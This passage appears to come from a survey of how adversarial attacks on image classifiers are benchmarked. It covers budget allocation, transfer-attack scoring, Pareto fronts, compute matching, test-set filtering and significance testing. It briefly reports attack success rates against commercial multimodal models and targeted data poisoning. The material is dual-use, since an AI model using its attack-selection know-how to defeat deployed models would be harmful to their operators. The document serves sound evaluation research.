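No attack in *AttackBench* matched the ideal, so combining attacks may give better results. For example, L is weaker than K, but running both and keeping the smaller change for each image gives the ideal result. A third attack that scored 80% by finding nearly the same changes as K would add almost nothing.

Running every attack in full is expensive, however. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a method for dividing one query budget among several attacks. They start with no attacks and consider giving each one more passes through the model, in steps of 100 and up to 1,000 for any single run. For each option they calculate:

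gain per query = increase in average optimality / additional passes

They choose the option with the highest gain and repeat until they have used up the budget or no option improves the score. This *greedy* method may not find the best division, but trying every division would take far too long.

The researchers designed combinations of attacks for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, using 17 defended models, and tested them on 13 others. At 4,000 passes, the L-infinity combination gave 3,200 to versions of APGD and 800 to FMN, while the L0 combination gave 3,200 to σ-zero. Tripling the budget to 12,000 raised average optimality on the 13 test models from 97.8% to 98.9% under L1, but only from 99.3% to 99.6% under L-infinity.

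The new combinations compare better with AutoAttack over the whole curve than at a single budget. With 12,000 passes, their optimality was at least as high as AutoAttack's in 35 of 39 comparisons across L1, L2 and L-infinity, including all 13 test models under L1. At the standard budgets, they did at least as well in 28 of the 39. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was ahead at the standard budget by an average of 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

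Neither test is neutral, because the researchers chose their combinations to maximise optimality, while AutoAttack works at one budget at a time. To score AutoAttack by optimality, they ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines, which adds some error. Someone testing a defence only at 8/255 has little reason to switch from AutoAttack, but the new method better suits anyone who needs the whole curve.

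The choice of budget also affects rankings of defences. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. When they varied the L-infinity budget on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places.

Curves can also shorten testing, because further passes can only lower a defence's estimated robust accuracy. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, more testing can't raise it above the older one. In one such case, researchers could reject a defence after a third of the full budget.

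### The case for measuring distortion in transfer attacks

Papers on transfer attacks usually report success at one or a few distortion budgets. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, argue that distortion should be central to the evaluation. Suppose an attacker uses a robust surrogate model to attack a weak one. Fooling the surrogate takes a large change, which will probably fool the weak model too. The high success rate is therefore little evidence that the surrogate gave the attack a good direction.

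They therefore separate the direction of the change from its size. They take the direction from the surrogate and then scale the change up or down to find the smallest version that fools the target model. For comparison, they run white-box attacks on the target and black-box attacks that see only its predicted label. Their score is the area between the transfer and black-box curves divided by the area between the white-box and black-box curves. In terms of mean distortion, this is:

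transfer score = (black-box − transfer) / (black-box − white-box)

A score of 1 means the transfer attack does as well as the white-box attacks, and 0 means it does only as well as the black-box ones. If the mean distortions are 1 for white-box, 9 for black-box and 5 for transfer, the score is 0.5. If the mean distortion for transfer is 13 instead, the score is −0.5.

They tested three transfer attacks with 48 ImageNet models and 100 images that every model classified correctly, leaving out surrogates with designs similar to the target's. The scores depended heavily on how they chose the surrogate:

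| Choice of surrogate | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each image, known only afterwards | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| FiT, their selection method | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| Highest success rate | −0.21 | −0.24 | −1.14 |

With a random surrogate, all three attacks needed more distortion on average than the black-box attacks. Choosing a surrogate by success rate was even worse than choosing at random, which supports the argument that this method favours surrogates that are hard to fool. FiT instead favours surrogates whose changes fool the attacker's other models with little distortion, and whose answers on 200 ordinary images are similar to the target's. The case against success rates is weaker when the attacker combines three surrogates, because choosing by success rate then beat random choice for every attack. For DI, the scores were 0.53 and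 0.43 respectively.

Because the score depends on means, a few images can affect it greatly. For one photograph of a computer mouse, DI needed a root-mean-square change of 5.6 (on the 0 to 255 scale) with the best surrogate and 87.8, which is enough to ruin the picture, with the worst. The method also assumes that the attacker can find the right size for the change, which takes a few queries to the target. An attacker who can't query the target has to choose a size in advance, so the success rate at a stated budget is still the right measure in that case. Plotting the success rate over several budgets would show how much a larger change helps.

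### Pareto comparison

Any single score involves a choice of weights. The area under a curve gives equal weight to every budget up to the limit, so the choice of limit matters. If straight lines join the points for H and J, starting from zero, J's average success rate up to 16/255 is slightly higher than H's (53% against 52%), but up to 8/255 H's is much higher (38% against 26%). Neither limit is correct unless the threat model justifies it.

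A Pareto comparison doesn't require choosing weights. One attack *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The attacks that no other attack dominates form the *Pareto front*. If the measures are success rates at different budgets, B dominates A in the earlier example, but neither H nor J dominates the other.

Sheatsley and colleagues apply this idea to their 576 attacks. At each budget, they take the lowest model accuracy that any attack achieves, which gives a lower boundary for all the curves. They rank each attack by the area between its curve and this boundary. The boundary uses the one attack that does best over all the images at each budget, whereas the ideal attack in *AttackBench* can use a different attack for each image.

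Ranking attacks by a single accuracy threshold can also hide a strong attack. On MNIST under L2, DeepFool and a similar attack called FAB cut accuracy steeply with almost no change to the images. But neither brought accuracy below 1%, so they came 136th and 137th out of 192 in a ranking by the change needed to reach that level. Carlini and Wagner's attack came 69th, although it reduced accuracy much less when only small changes were allowed.

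The rankings did not carry over well to other settings. In one L2 test on MNIST, the ten best attacks against an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against a robust one. A Pareto front for one model is therefore weak evidence of which attacks will perform best against another.

Pareto comparison can also combine success with stealth. Take the seven attacks shown earlier from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of transfer attacks, and compare them by success rate on Inception-v3 and by LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference:

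| Attack | Success | LPIPS (lower is closer) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6% | 0.175 | none |
| MI | 55.8% | 0.290 | DI, RFA, FIA, GAPF |
| DI | 69.8% | 0.176 | none |
| RFA | 81.1% | 0.226 | FIA |
| FIA | 88.4% | 0.225 | none |
| CDA | 97.8% | 0.337 | GAPF |
| GAPF | 99.2% | 0.250 | none |

Three attacks can be ruled out without deciding how many points of success a given amount of visible change is worth. This result is still sensitive to small differences. PGD stays on the Pareto front because its LPIPS is 0.001 lower than DI's, and RFA is ruled out because its LPIPS is 0.001 higher than FIA's.

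Adding more measures makes it harder to rule out any attack. If the comparison includes all five visibility indices from the benchmark, RFA is no longer dominated because it has the best SSIM, and MI is no longer dominated because its FID is better than that of every attack with a higher success rate. Only CDA is still dominated. Researchers should therefore choose a few measures that matter for the stated attacker before they see the results.

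Which attack on the front to choose can then depend on what the attacker needs. An attacker who needs an LPIPS below 0.2 would choose DI, and one who needs at least 95% success would choose GAPF.

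## Matching iterations, queries and running time

Two attacks can have the same perturbation budget and still use very different amounts of computation and information. If one makes 10,000 queries and the other 100, a higher success rate for the first is only weak evidence that its method is better.

### What an attack can spend

Most attacks change the image in many small steps, or iterations. One iteration may take a single gradient computation, or dozens if the attack averages the gradient over many altered copies of the image. Attackers can also use queries to the target model, surrogate models, auxiliary data (such as images similar to the target model's training set) and time. Which of these runs out first depends on the attacker:

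| Attacker | Limits that usually matter | Limits that usually don't |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Gradient computations, time | Queries, because the attacker runs the model directly |
| Transfer | Surrogates, auxiliary data, computing time | Queries, because the attacker sends only the finished image |
| Query-based | Queries, and how much each answer reveals | Computing time, unless the method is slow |

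Attackers can often trade one resource for another. The BASES attack by Cai and colleagues needs few queries because it adjusts only the weights of its 20 surrogate models instead of searching over every pixel value. An attacker with no surrogates could first train a copy of the target model on its answers, but Suya and colleagues cite a copying method that needs at least four million queries for a CIFAR-10 model. That averages at least 4,000 queries per image if 1,000 images are attacked, and at least four if a million are. Set-up queries like these are best reported separately from the queries used to attack each image.

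The type of surrogate also affects how well transfer attacks work. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares attackers limited to undefended surrogates with attackers who can also use defended ones. Access to defended surrogates increased the expected loss of accuracy by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 (to 3.73 times its original value) and by 4.22 points on ImageNet (to 2.15 times). Benchmarks that supply only undefended surrogates therefore underestimate transfer attacks on defended models.

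### A map of access and data

Suya and colleagues sort black-box attacks by four assumptions about the attacker:

- **Query access:** whether the attacker can query the target model before the final attempt.
- **Feedback:** whether each answer contains only the top label, scores for the top few classes, or scores for every class.
- **Quality of auxiliary data:** whether the attacker's data overlaps completely, partly or not at all with the target model's training data.
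- **Quantity of auxiliary data:** whether there is enough to train a useful model.

If the attacker has a ready-made surrogate but no data, they classify the attack by the quality of the surrogate's training data.

The scheme gives 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. Nobody had studied attackers with plenty of data that overlaps only partly with the target's, though anyone could collect such data from the internet. Only one earlier attack was designed to work with scores from just the top few classes, the output most commercial services return.

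A query also helps an attacker more when the model returns more detailed output. With 10,000 queries per image, the best targeted attack that used only labels succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that used every score succeeded almost always. Equal query budgets therefore make a comparison fair only when both attackers get the same kind of output.

### A lead that came from the surrogates

ODS-RGF is a query-based attack that uses surrogate models to choose which changes to try on the target. Its developers reported that it needed fewer queries than the Square attack, a random search that uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They built adversarial examples on the surrogates, sent them to the target, and ran Square only on the images whose adversarial examples failed.

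| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square after a transfer attempt | 100% | 117 |

The combined attack needed less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries and never failed. Most of its successes must have come from the transfer attempt. If a transferred image needs one query and the others need Square's usual 2,317, a mean of 117 implies that about 95% of images transferred on the first query.

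This overturns the claim that ODS-RGF was the best attack for someone with those surrogates, but it doesn't show that the combined attack is always better. With surrogates unlike the target, few images would transfer and the combined attack's query count would rise towards that of plain Square, so ODS-RGF might again be the better attack.

### Iterations that cost different amounts

Papers on transfer attacks usually give every attack the same number of iterations. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) ran each attack for 100 iterations and also allowed only one altered copy of the image per iteration when testing ways of altering it between steps.

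Their best combination of techniques reduced the average accuracy of the target models to 42.42%. Adding SI, which rescales the image, weakened the attack and raised accuracy to 43.12%. Adding Admix, which also blends in parts of other images, raised it to 44.11%. In their original form, both techniques average the gradient over several copies of the image, so some of their published advantage may come from the extra computation. These differences are small, however, and both techniques helped in some other combinations.

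In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100 transfer attacks and ran each untargeted one for 10 iterations. Two newer attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, had average success rates of 36.3% and 39.9%, compared with 52.7% for the older VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the newer papers made unfair comparisons.

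That may be right, but their own test gives the attacks unequal amounts of computation. VMI-FGSM averages the gradient over neighbouring images at every step. With 20 neighbours, 10 iterations take about 210 gradient computations, while AI-FGTM takes 10. Wang and colleagues ask authors to report how much computation their attacks use, which would show this kind of difference.

### Ranking transfer attacks by running time

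Suya and colleagues argue that real attackers care about what they can achieve in the time available and have no reason to stop after a fixed number of iterations. They tested 11 transfer attacks on 100 ImageNet images, using four surrogate models and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Papers usually ran untargeted attacks for 10 iterations, and one of the few with targeted tests used 40 for those. Suya and colleagues ran the targeted attacks for 100 iterations, and again for 30 minutes per batch of five images.

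At equal iterations, SMI-FGSM, which combines gradients from different regions of the image, did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with resized and padded copies. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, so it did better than SMI-FGSM when both had equal time. MIDI-FGSM and Admix-FGSM seemed close at equal iterations, but MIDI-FGSM's success rate on one target model rose from under 20% to nearly 80% before Admix-FGSM had finished 40 iterations.

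The slight lead at equal iterations could be due to chance, since the test used only 100 images. The difference in speed is more important, but it partly depends on the equipment. Every attack ran on batches of five images so that all of the attacks would fit in the memory of one graphics card. An attack that needs less memory could have processed more images at once, but the test did not measure that advantage.

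Query-based attacks can also rank differently when they are matched by running time instead of number of queries. BayesOpt chooses each query with a statistical model of all the previous ones, which becomes very slow as the queries accumulate. RayS uses a search that needs much less computation. When both attacks had access only to labels, BayesOpt had the higher success rate for a small number of queries, but RayS had a much higher one for the same running time. An attacker who pays for each query or fears detection might therefore choose BayesOpt, while one who has an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware can query it freely and would choose RayS.

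When the attacks had access to every score, Square beat BayesOpt on both measures. These tests were untargeted, and many of the images were easy to attack. Square's first query, which is random noise, fooled the model about 35% of the time.

### When to stop

A transfer attacker can't see whether more iterations are helping against the target. In Suya and colleagues' tests, the attacks fooled the surrogates on every image almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and rising. Stopping at that point would have given up most of the success the attacks could have reached on the target.

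Stopping when the surrogate loss levels off is also unreliable. In an untargeted attack on a defended model, success against that model peaked after about 10 iterations, but the surrogate loss kept changing until the end of the run.

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, found the same problem in a larger comparison. Most of the untargeted transfer attacks they tested levelled off by about 50 iterations. Several attacks that use momentum did best at 10, the number their developers had recommended, and then got worse. These attacks therefore have an advantage when all attacks are compared at 10 iterations, which shifts to the others at 50.

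Zheng and colleagues suggest that the accumulated momentum eventually pushes the image in the wrong direction. When they adjusted the step size, three of the momentum attacks came close to or exceeded their 10-iteration results at 50 iterations. The decline therefore came partly from using the same step size for every attack in the main test.

Targeted attacks usually need more iterations than untargeted ones, as Zhao, Liu and Larson found, but running them for too many can lower their success rate. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports average targeted success of 69.5% after 100 iterations, 85.5% after 300 and 82.5% after 400 on six commercial models that read images and text.

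### The cost of finding good settings

An attack's other settings, such as step size, can matter as much as the number of steps. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) examined ten attacks in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* to find out why correct experiments can rank attacks in opposite orders. One reason was that success-rate curves can cross. On CIFAR-10, a momentum attack had a higher success rate than BIM, a plain iterative attack, until both were close to 100%, where the order reversed. Another reason was that the best settings changed with perturbation size. Researchers also had no standard way to compare whole curves. Twelve of the attack papers surveyed included curves, but none summarized them as a number.

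To solve this, they divide the range of perturbation sizes into equal parts, run each attack with many settings, and keep the best result in each part. They then join these points into a curve and measure the area under it. They recommend fitting a fifth-order polynomial because simpler ones gave success rates below 0% or above 100%. Joining the points with straight lines would avoid that problem.

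Keeping the best result assumes the attacker has already found the right settings, perhaps by practising on a similar system. Wu and colleagues state this assumption, but the resulting curve doesn't include the effort spent practising. An attack with many settings also has more chances to produce a good result.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, show how much computation tuning can require. They tuned every attack before comparing it with their own, trying one setting for the SparseFool attack and 96 for Carlini and Wagner's, with five repetitions of each. At 1,000 steps per run, five repetitions of 96 settings would take 480,000 steps for a single image.

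After tuning, the new L2 attack came close to its best result in 10 to 20 passes through the model, while Carlini and Wagner's often needed several hundred. Carlini and Wagner's attack was also much more sensitive to its settings. Changing its learning rate by a factor of ten made its results almost 50% worse, while changing the new attack's main setting by a factor of 100 made its results less than 15% worse.

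Good results after tuning don't guarantee good results in ordinary use. *AttackBench* tested the same attack, which it calls BB, and the Foolbox version failed on most CIFAR-10 images. A fair comparison gives each attack the same number of trial runs and reports that number.

### How rankings change with the budget

Zheng and colleagues tested 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks. Among the query-based attacks that see the model's scores, none succeeded on more than 31% of images at an L-infinity budget of 1/255. At 32/255, the NES attack reached 79% and all the others reached 100%. Results at either extreme are little help in judging which attack is best.

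As the perturbation budget grew, success rates rose at a similar pace for most transfer attacks. FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA were exceptions: they did very well with large budgets, but their success rates dropped more than the others' with small ones. Zheng and colleagues explain that these attacks work by changing what the image appears to show. In one example, IAA gradually gave a picture of a dam the features of a bubble, but the model's prediction changed only when those features were fairly obvious. Testing only at 16/255 would probably overstate how well these four attacks work.

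As the number of queries grew, MCG, PRGF, BASES and CG-attack improved fastest. All four use surrogates, while Square and many of the others do not. The ranking is useful to an attacker who has suitable surrogates, but, like the original comparison of ODS-RGF with Square, it can't show whether the leading attacks have a better search method or only benefit from their surrogates.

### Averages that reward failure

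Zheng and colleagues calculate the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks only. An attack that fails on difficult images can therefore appear to need few queries, just as a weak attack can appear stealthy when its distortion is averaged over successes only.

Suppose 40 of 100 images are easy and 60 are hard, and the limit is 10,000 queries per image. Attack V needs 100 queries for each easy image and fails on all the hard ones. Attack W needs 80 queries for each easy image and 4,000 for each of 50 hard ones, and fails on the other 10 hard images.

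| | Attack V | Attack W |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | 90% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 100 | 2,258 |
| Median queries, successes only | 100 | 4,000 |
| Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 | 6,040 | 3,032 |
| Median queries, all images | over 10,000 | 4,000 |

W does at least as well as V on every image, but V looks better on both figures calculated from successes alone. Dividing the mean by the success rate doesn't solve this, because the ratio would be 250 for V and about 2,500 for W. Zheng and colleagues use that ratio to compare how hard different models are to attack.

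Counting each failed image as using the full query limit includes every image in the mean, but the mean then depends on the limit. Suppose one attack succeeds on 90% of images with 100 queries each, and another succeeds on 95% with 1,000 each. With a limit of 10,000 queries, their means are 1,090 and 1,450. If the limit is 100,000 and the same images still fail, the means are 10,090 and 5,950, so the second attack now has the lower mean.

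The median over all images doesn't depend on the limit as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of them within that limit. However, the median doesn't reflect performance on the harder half, so an attack that fails on 49% of all images can have the same median as one that never fails.

A curve of success rate against queries avoids both problems. V's curve rises to 40% at 100 queries and stays there. W's reaches 40% at 80 queries and 90% at 4,000, so it is never below V's. The curve also contains the mean with failures counted in full, which equals the area above the curve up to the limit:

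mean queries, with failures counted as L = ∫₀ᴸ (1 − S(q)) dq

Here L is the limit and S(q) is the share of images on which the attack has succeeded after q queries. Readers can calculate this mean for any limit the curve covers. If two curves cross, the better attack depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

Attacks that use only the model's predicted labels need a slightly different curve. Some start from an image that is already misclassified, so without a perturbation budget they succeed almost from the first query. Researchers can plot the size of the remaining perturbation against the number of queries, as Zheng and colleagues do, or count a success only once the perturbation is within the budget.

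Abandoning hard images can make sense for an attacker who doesn't mind which image succeeds. The relevant measure is then the total number of queries, including those used on failures, divided by the number of successes. If V stops after 500 queries on each image, it uses 850 queries per success, but W would use 830 with the same limit. A comparison should therefore apply the same stopping rule to both attacks.

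### Equal iterations, equal time or convergence

Researchers disagree about what to hold equal when comparing attacks, and each choice measures something different. Li et al. and Wang et al. fix the number of iterations, Suya et al. prefer running time, and Carlini et al. recommend running attacks until they converge.

Comparing attacks at equal iterations shows which one gains more from each step. This is useful for improving a method, provided that the steps take about the same amount of computation. Otherwise, it is better to count gradient computations, as *AttackBench* does by limiting passes through the model. This count doesn't depend on the computer, so other researchers can reproduce it.

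Comparing attacks at equal running time shows which one to choose for a particular machine and deadline. It includes work that a gradient count misses, such as the time BayesOpt spends choosing queries, which it does slowly. But the result also depends on the quality of the code and how well the hardware suits each attack, so the ranking may change on another computer. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that both approaches have merits, and papers can easily report both.

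Running an attack to convergence shows how much it can achieve when its iterations aren't limited, which is what someone testing a defence needs to know. A white-box attacker can save the best adversarial example found so far, so extra steps never make the result worse. A transfer attacker can't do this without querying the target, so reporting a transfer attack's highest success rate across iterations assumes knowledge that the attacker doesn't have. It is fairer to choose the number of iterations for each attack on a separate set of models and then test the attack once on the target.

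## Matching test sets and testing whether a difference is real

A fair comparison of two attacks requires the same test images as well as equal budgets. Even then, a small difference may be due to chance, because the test images are only a sample of the inputs an attacker could encounter.

### Test sets in common use

CIFAR-10 is small enough that researchers usually attack all 10,000 test images. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 larger images, so most papers use a sample. Dong and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random and gave each a random wrong class as its target. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) follows the guidelines of *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defences, which specify the full CIFAR-10 test set and a fixed set of 5,000 ImageNet images. Later papers can use the same images when the set is fixed, but with a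 random sample they can do so only if the researchers publish the list.

The third common choice is the set of 1,000 images with assigned targets from the NIPS 2017 competition, which Zhao, Liu and Larson used. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the organisers collected pictures that were in no public dataset, so that entrants could not have overfitted to them. They labelled the pictures with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. The 1,000 images are the development set, and the organisers scored the final round on another 5,000 that they kept secret. After years of reuse, the development images are no longer unfamiliar to researchers.

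*SCOOTER* rejected this set for its human study. Some of the images have watermarks or look edited before any attack, and all have a standard size, which is unrealistic. The study also needed images that the attacked model classifies easily, so that no attack would succeed just because an image was already hard to classify.

### What each filter does to the success rate

Most papers discard some images before they calculate a success rate. Suppose a transfer attack alters 1,000 images, and several models, including the target, classified the originals:

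| Group of images | Number | Target model wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Every model was right | 500 | 150 |
| Target was right, another model was wrong | 300 | 210 |
| Target was already wrong | 200 | 200 |

Suppose also that the attack fooled the surrogate on 250 of the first 500 images, and that 140 of those fooled the target too. The same attack then has four success rates:

| Images kept | Success rate |
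|---|---|
| All | 560/1,000 = 56% |
| Target was right | 360/800 = 45% |
| Every model was right | 150/500 = 30% |
| Every model was right and the attack fooled the surrogate | 140/250 = 56% |

The numbers are invented, but the drop from 45% to 30% is plausible, because images that confuse one model tend to be easier to attack on another.

Testing only on images that the target model classified correctly is fair to every attack on that model, because they all get the same images, but it gives each model its own test set. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, tested ten models this way, and their three CIFAR-100 test sets ranged from 6,734 to 7,522 images. They compared attacks only within each model.

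Keeping only images that every model classified correctly tests all the models on the same images, but one weak model can exclude a large share of them. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) kept only images that seven ImageNet models, including the old and fairly inaccurate AlexNet, all classified correctly. That left 19,025 images, or 38%.

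The filter also guarantees correct predictions on clean images only for the models it includes. In the benchmark of 23 transfer attacks by Zhao and colleagues, four standard networks had classified every image correctly, but one of the defended models, AT, had a clean accuracy of only 77.8% on the same images. An attack that did nothing would therefore have had a success rate of 22.2% against AT. PGD scored 22.1%, and all but one of the other attacks scored between 21.7% and 26.0%. These rates look like modest successes if the clean accuracy isn't reported, but most of the attacks added almost nothing to the model's error rate.

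The conditional transfer rate is computed only on the images where the attack fooled the surrogate, so it leaves out the attack's failures on the surrogate. It also scores each attack on a different set of images, which makes this the worst filter for comparing attacks. Zhao and colleagues instead count every image, whether or not the attack fooled the surrogate.

### Easy and hard inputs

Ozbulak and colleagues built attacks on each of their seven models and tried them on the other six, which gave every image 42 chances to transfer. On average over three attacks, 585 images transferred fewer than five times and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times. About half of the 19,025 images were misclassified by at least one model after only ordinary noise or a change of contrast, within the same limit of 38/255 as the attacks.

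The differences can be larger still in targeted data poisoning, where the attacker alters some of the training data so that the model gives one particular test image a chosen wrong label. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, aiming at each of the nine wrong classes in turn. They altered 1% of the training data and trained eight models for each of the 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks had a success rate near that average. All eight models gave the chosen label in 58.67% of the attacks, while fewer than 40% of the models did so in another 17.44%.

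They could predict much of this without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models, recorded the models' predictions for each image after each of 40 passes through the training data, and measured how often those predictions were right. For planes, the attack succeeded on 47.28% of attempts on the 50 images that clean models got right most often, and 93.83% on the 50 they got right least often.

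The model may have given some of the easy images a chosen wrong label before any poisoning, and these would count as successes that the attack didn't cause. This can't explain the gap. Even if all 50 images had started with one of the nine wrong labels, leaving out those 50 image-label pairs would lower the success rate only from 93.83% to about 93%.

A test set's mix of easy and hard images can therefore affect the success rate more than the choice of attack does. With these two rates, the same attack succeeds on 84.5% of a set that is 80% easy images and on 56.6% of a set that is 20% easy.

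Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest images, arguing that security is about the worst case. That is appropriate when an attacker needs one particular image misclassified, but not when the attacker can choose among many, so it seems better to report success on both hard and easy images. The measure of difficulty also needs checking, because it failed on TinyImageNet, a set with 200 classes. In one test, the success rate was 65.6% on the supposedly hard images and 25% on the supposedly easy ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to undertrained models.

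A model that is easy to fool can hide differences between attacks, just as a large budget can. Nearly all the transfer attacks that Suya and colleagues tried had success rates of almost 100% against standard models, but against a model trained to resist attacks, the best and worst differed by about 30 percentage points.

### The margin of error

If the test images are a random sample, the standard error of a success rate p over n images is:

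SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of the time, the rate found will lie within 1.96 standard errors of the rate for all such images. For a success rate of 65%, the margins are:

| Images | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.3 points |
| 500 | ±4.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points |

Ozbulak and colleagues measured this variation by drawing 1,000 of their images at random, 10,000 times. Transfer success rates in the highest and lowest samples differed by up to 12.5 points. This is about what the formula predicts, though they take it as a warning about the choice of images. At a rate near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the two extremes of 10,000 samples usually lie nearly eight standard errors apart, or about 12 points. But if two papers each use only one sample, their results should differ by less than 4.4 points 95% of the time.

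Ozbulak and colleagues reduced the largest difference to 7.6 points by excluding the images on which the model was most and least confident. This makes the results more stable, but the results then apply only to images of medium difficulty.

The simple margin is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds on 97 of 100 images, the simple margin gives a range of 93.7% to 100.3%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives 91.5% to 99.0%. *Position* (2025) argues against using the simple margin when language models are tested on fewer than a few hundred items. It found that Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated reliability in small samples.

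*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested attacks on commercial models that read images, using 100 images per model. On Gemini-3.5-Flash, the paper's new attack scored 85%, with a Wilson interval of 76.7% to 90.7%, and an older attack scored 84%. The paper rightly advises caution about that one-point lead. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the new attack's two versions led by 44 to 61 points, which is too large to be explained by sampling error.

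### Comparing two attacks on the same images

Suppose attacks A and B each alter the same 1,000 images, with these results:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 580 | 70 | 650 |
| A fails | 40 | 310 | 350 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

A leads by 65% to 62%. If the two rates came from separate samples, the standard error of the lead would be:

√(0.65 × 0.35/1,000 + 0.62 × 0.38/1,000) ≈ 2.15 points

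Dividing the lead by its standard error gives z = 3/2.15 ≈ 1.4. This lead is not statistically significant, because by convention z must be at least 1.96, a threshold that luck alone would reach about 5% of the time.

But the samples are not separate. Both attacks found many of the same images easy and many of the same images hard, and this shared variation says nothing about which attack is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis when two language models answer the same questions, and the method works equally well for two attacks. Each image gets a score of +1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B succeeds and 0 otherwise. The average score is the lead, 0.03, and its standard error is:

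√((0.07 + 0.04 − 0.03²)/1,000) ≈ 1.04 points

The improved analysis of the same data gives a z of about 2.9 and a 95% range of roughly 1 to 5 points for A's lead.

McNemar's test uses only the 110 images on which the attacks disagree, and it leads to the same conclusion. If neither attack were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 70 to 40 would occur about 0.6% of the time. This probability would be the same if the 110 disagreements came from 10,000 images instead of 1,000, but the difference would matter less because the lead would be only 0.3 points instead of 3.

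Readers can't run a paired test from the percentages alone. Rates of 65% and 62% are also consistent with A alone succeeding on 30 images and B alone on none (z about 5.5), or with A alone succeeding on 380 and B alone on 350 (z about 1.1). An overlap between the two attacks' intervals, which are about 62% to 68% and 59% to 65% in the example, doesn't show that a lead is due to chance.

Even with pairing, a very small test set can't show that a small lead is real. With 100 images, an attack must lead by at least six images to reach significance on the exact version of McNemar's test, even if the other attack never succeeds on an image where the leading attack fails. The leads of one and four points over older attacks on Gemini-3.5-Flash therefore could not have been significant.

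Researchers can also work out beforehand how many images they need. Suppose exactly one of two attacks succeeds on 11% of images, and the true difference in their success rates is three points. A paired test needs about 950 images to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, while testing the attacks on separate samples would take about 4,000 images for each. For a one-point difference, even the paired test needs about 8,600. The usual 1,000 images are too few to reliably detect many of the one-point improvements in attack papers.

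### Many comparisons and repeated images

A researcher who makes 30 comparisons between equally good attacks should expect one or two to look significant by luck. Holm's correction allows for this by sorting the p-values (the probabilities of a result at least as extreme by luck alone) from smallest to largest, comparing the first with 5%/30, the second with 5%/29 and so on, and stopping at the first that is too large. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to every pair compared, not just the pairs a user wants to report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to a joint test of more than two systems on shared items.

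In October 2026, Shirian and Vadaei compared their attack with three others on ten models, using the same images, limits and number of steps, and tested the differences using exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction. Their attack's lead was significant in all 30 comparisons. The smallest lead was 2.52 points, with a range of 2.00 to 3.06.

Shirian and Vadaei's paper also shows that a significance test can't establish whether an attack was compared with the right competitors. In a separate comparison on three models, a version of APGD designed for the L1 norm beat their new attack every time, by 69% to 36% on one of them. They report this plainly and do not claim to have the strongest attack.

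Another common mistake is to treat repeated tests of the same image as independent. The NIPS 2017 competition ran every attack against every working defence, and the published scores imply 105 defences and 5,000 images, or 525,000 attempts per attack. The winning untargeted attack scored 78.16% and the runner-up 77.69%. If all the attempts were independent, z would be about 5.9, and the difference would clearly be real. But an image that fools one defence is more likely to fool another. If every defence gave the same result on each image, there would be only 5,000 independent results, and z would be about 0.6, which is not statistically significant.

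The truth lies somewhere between, and pairing would help, but we can't determine it from the scores alone. Researchers can solve this by treating all the results for one image as a cluster and calculating the error from differences between clusters. Miller found that this made standard errors up to three times as large on real language-model tests. The same method applies when researchers attack one image with several targets.

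Such errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A reported margin of error of 3 points should then be 5 to 7.5 points.

### Random seeds

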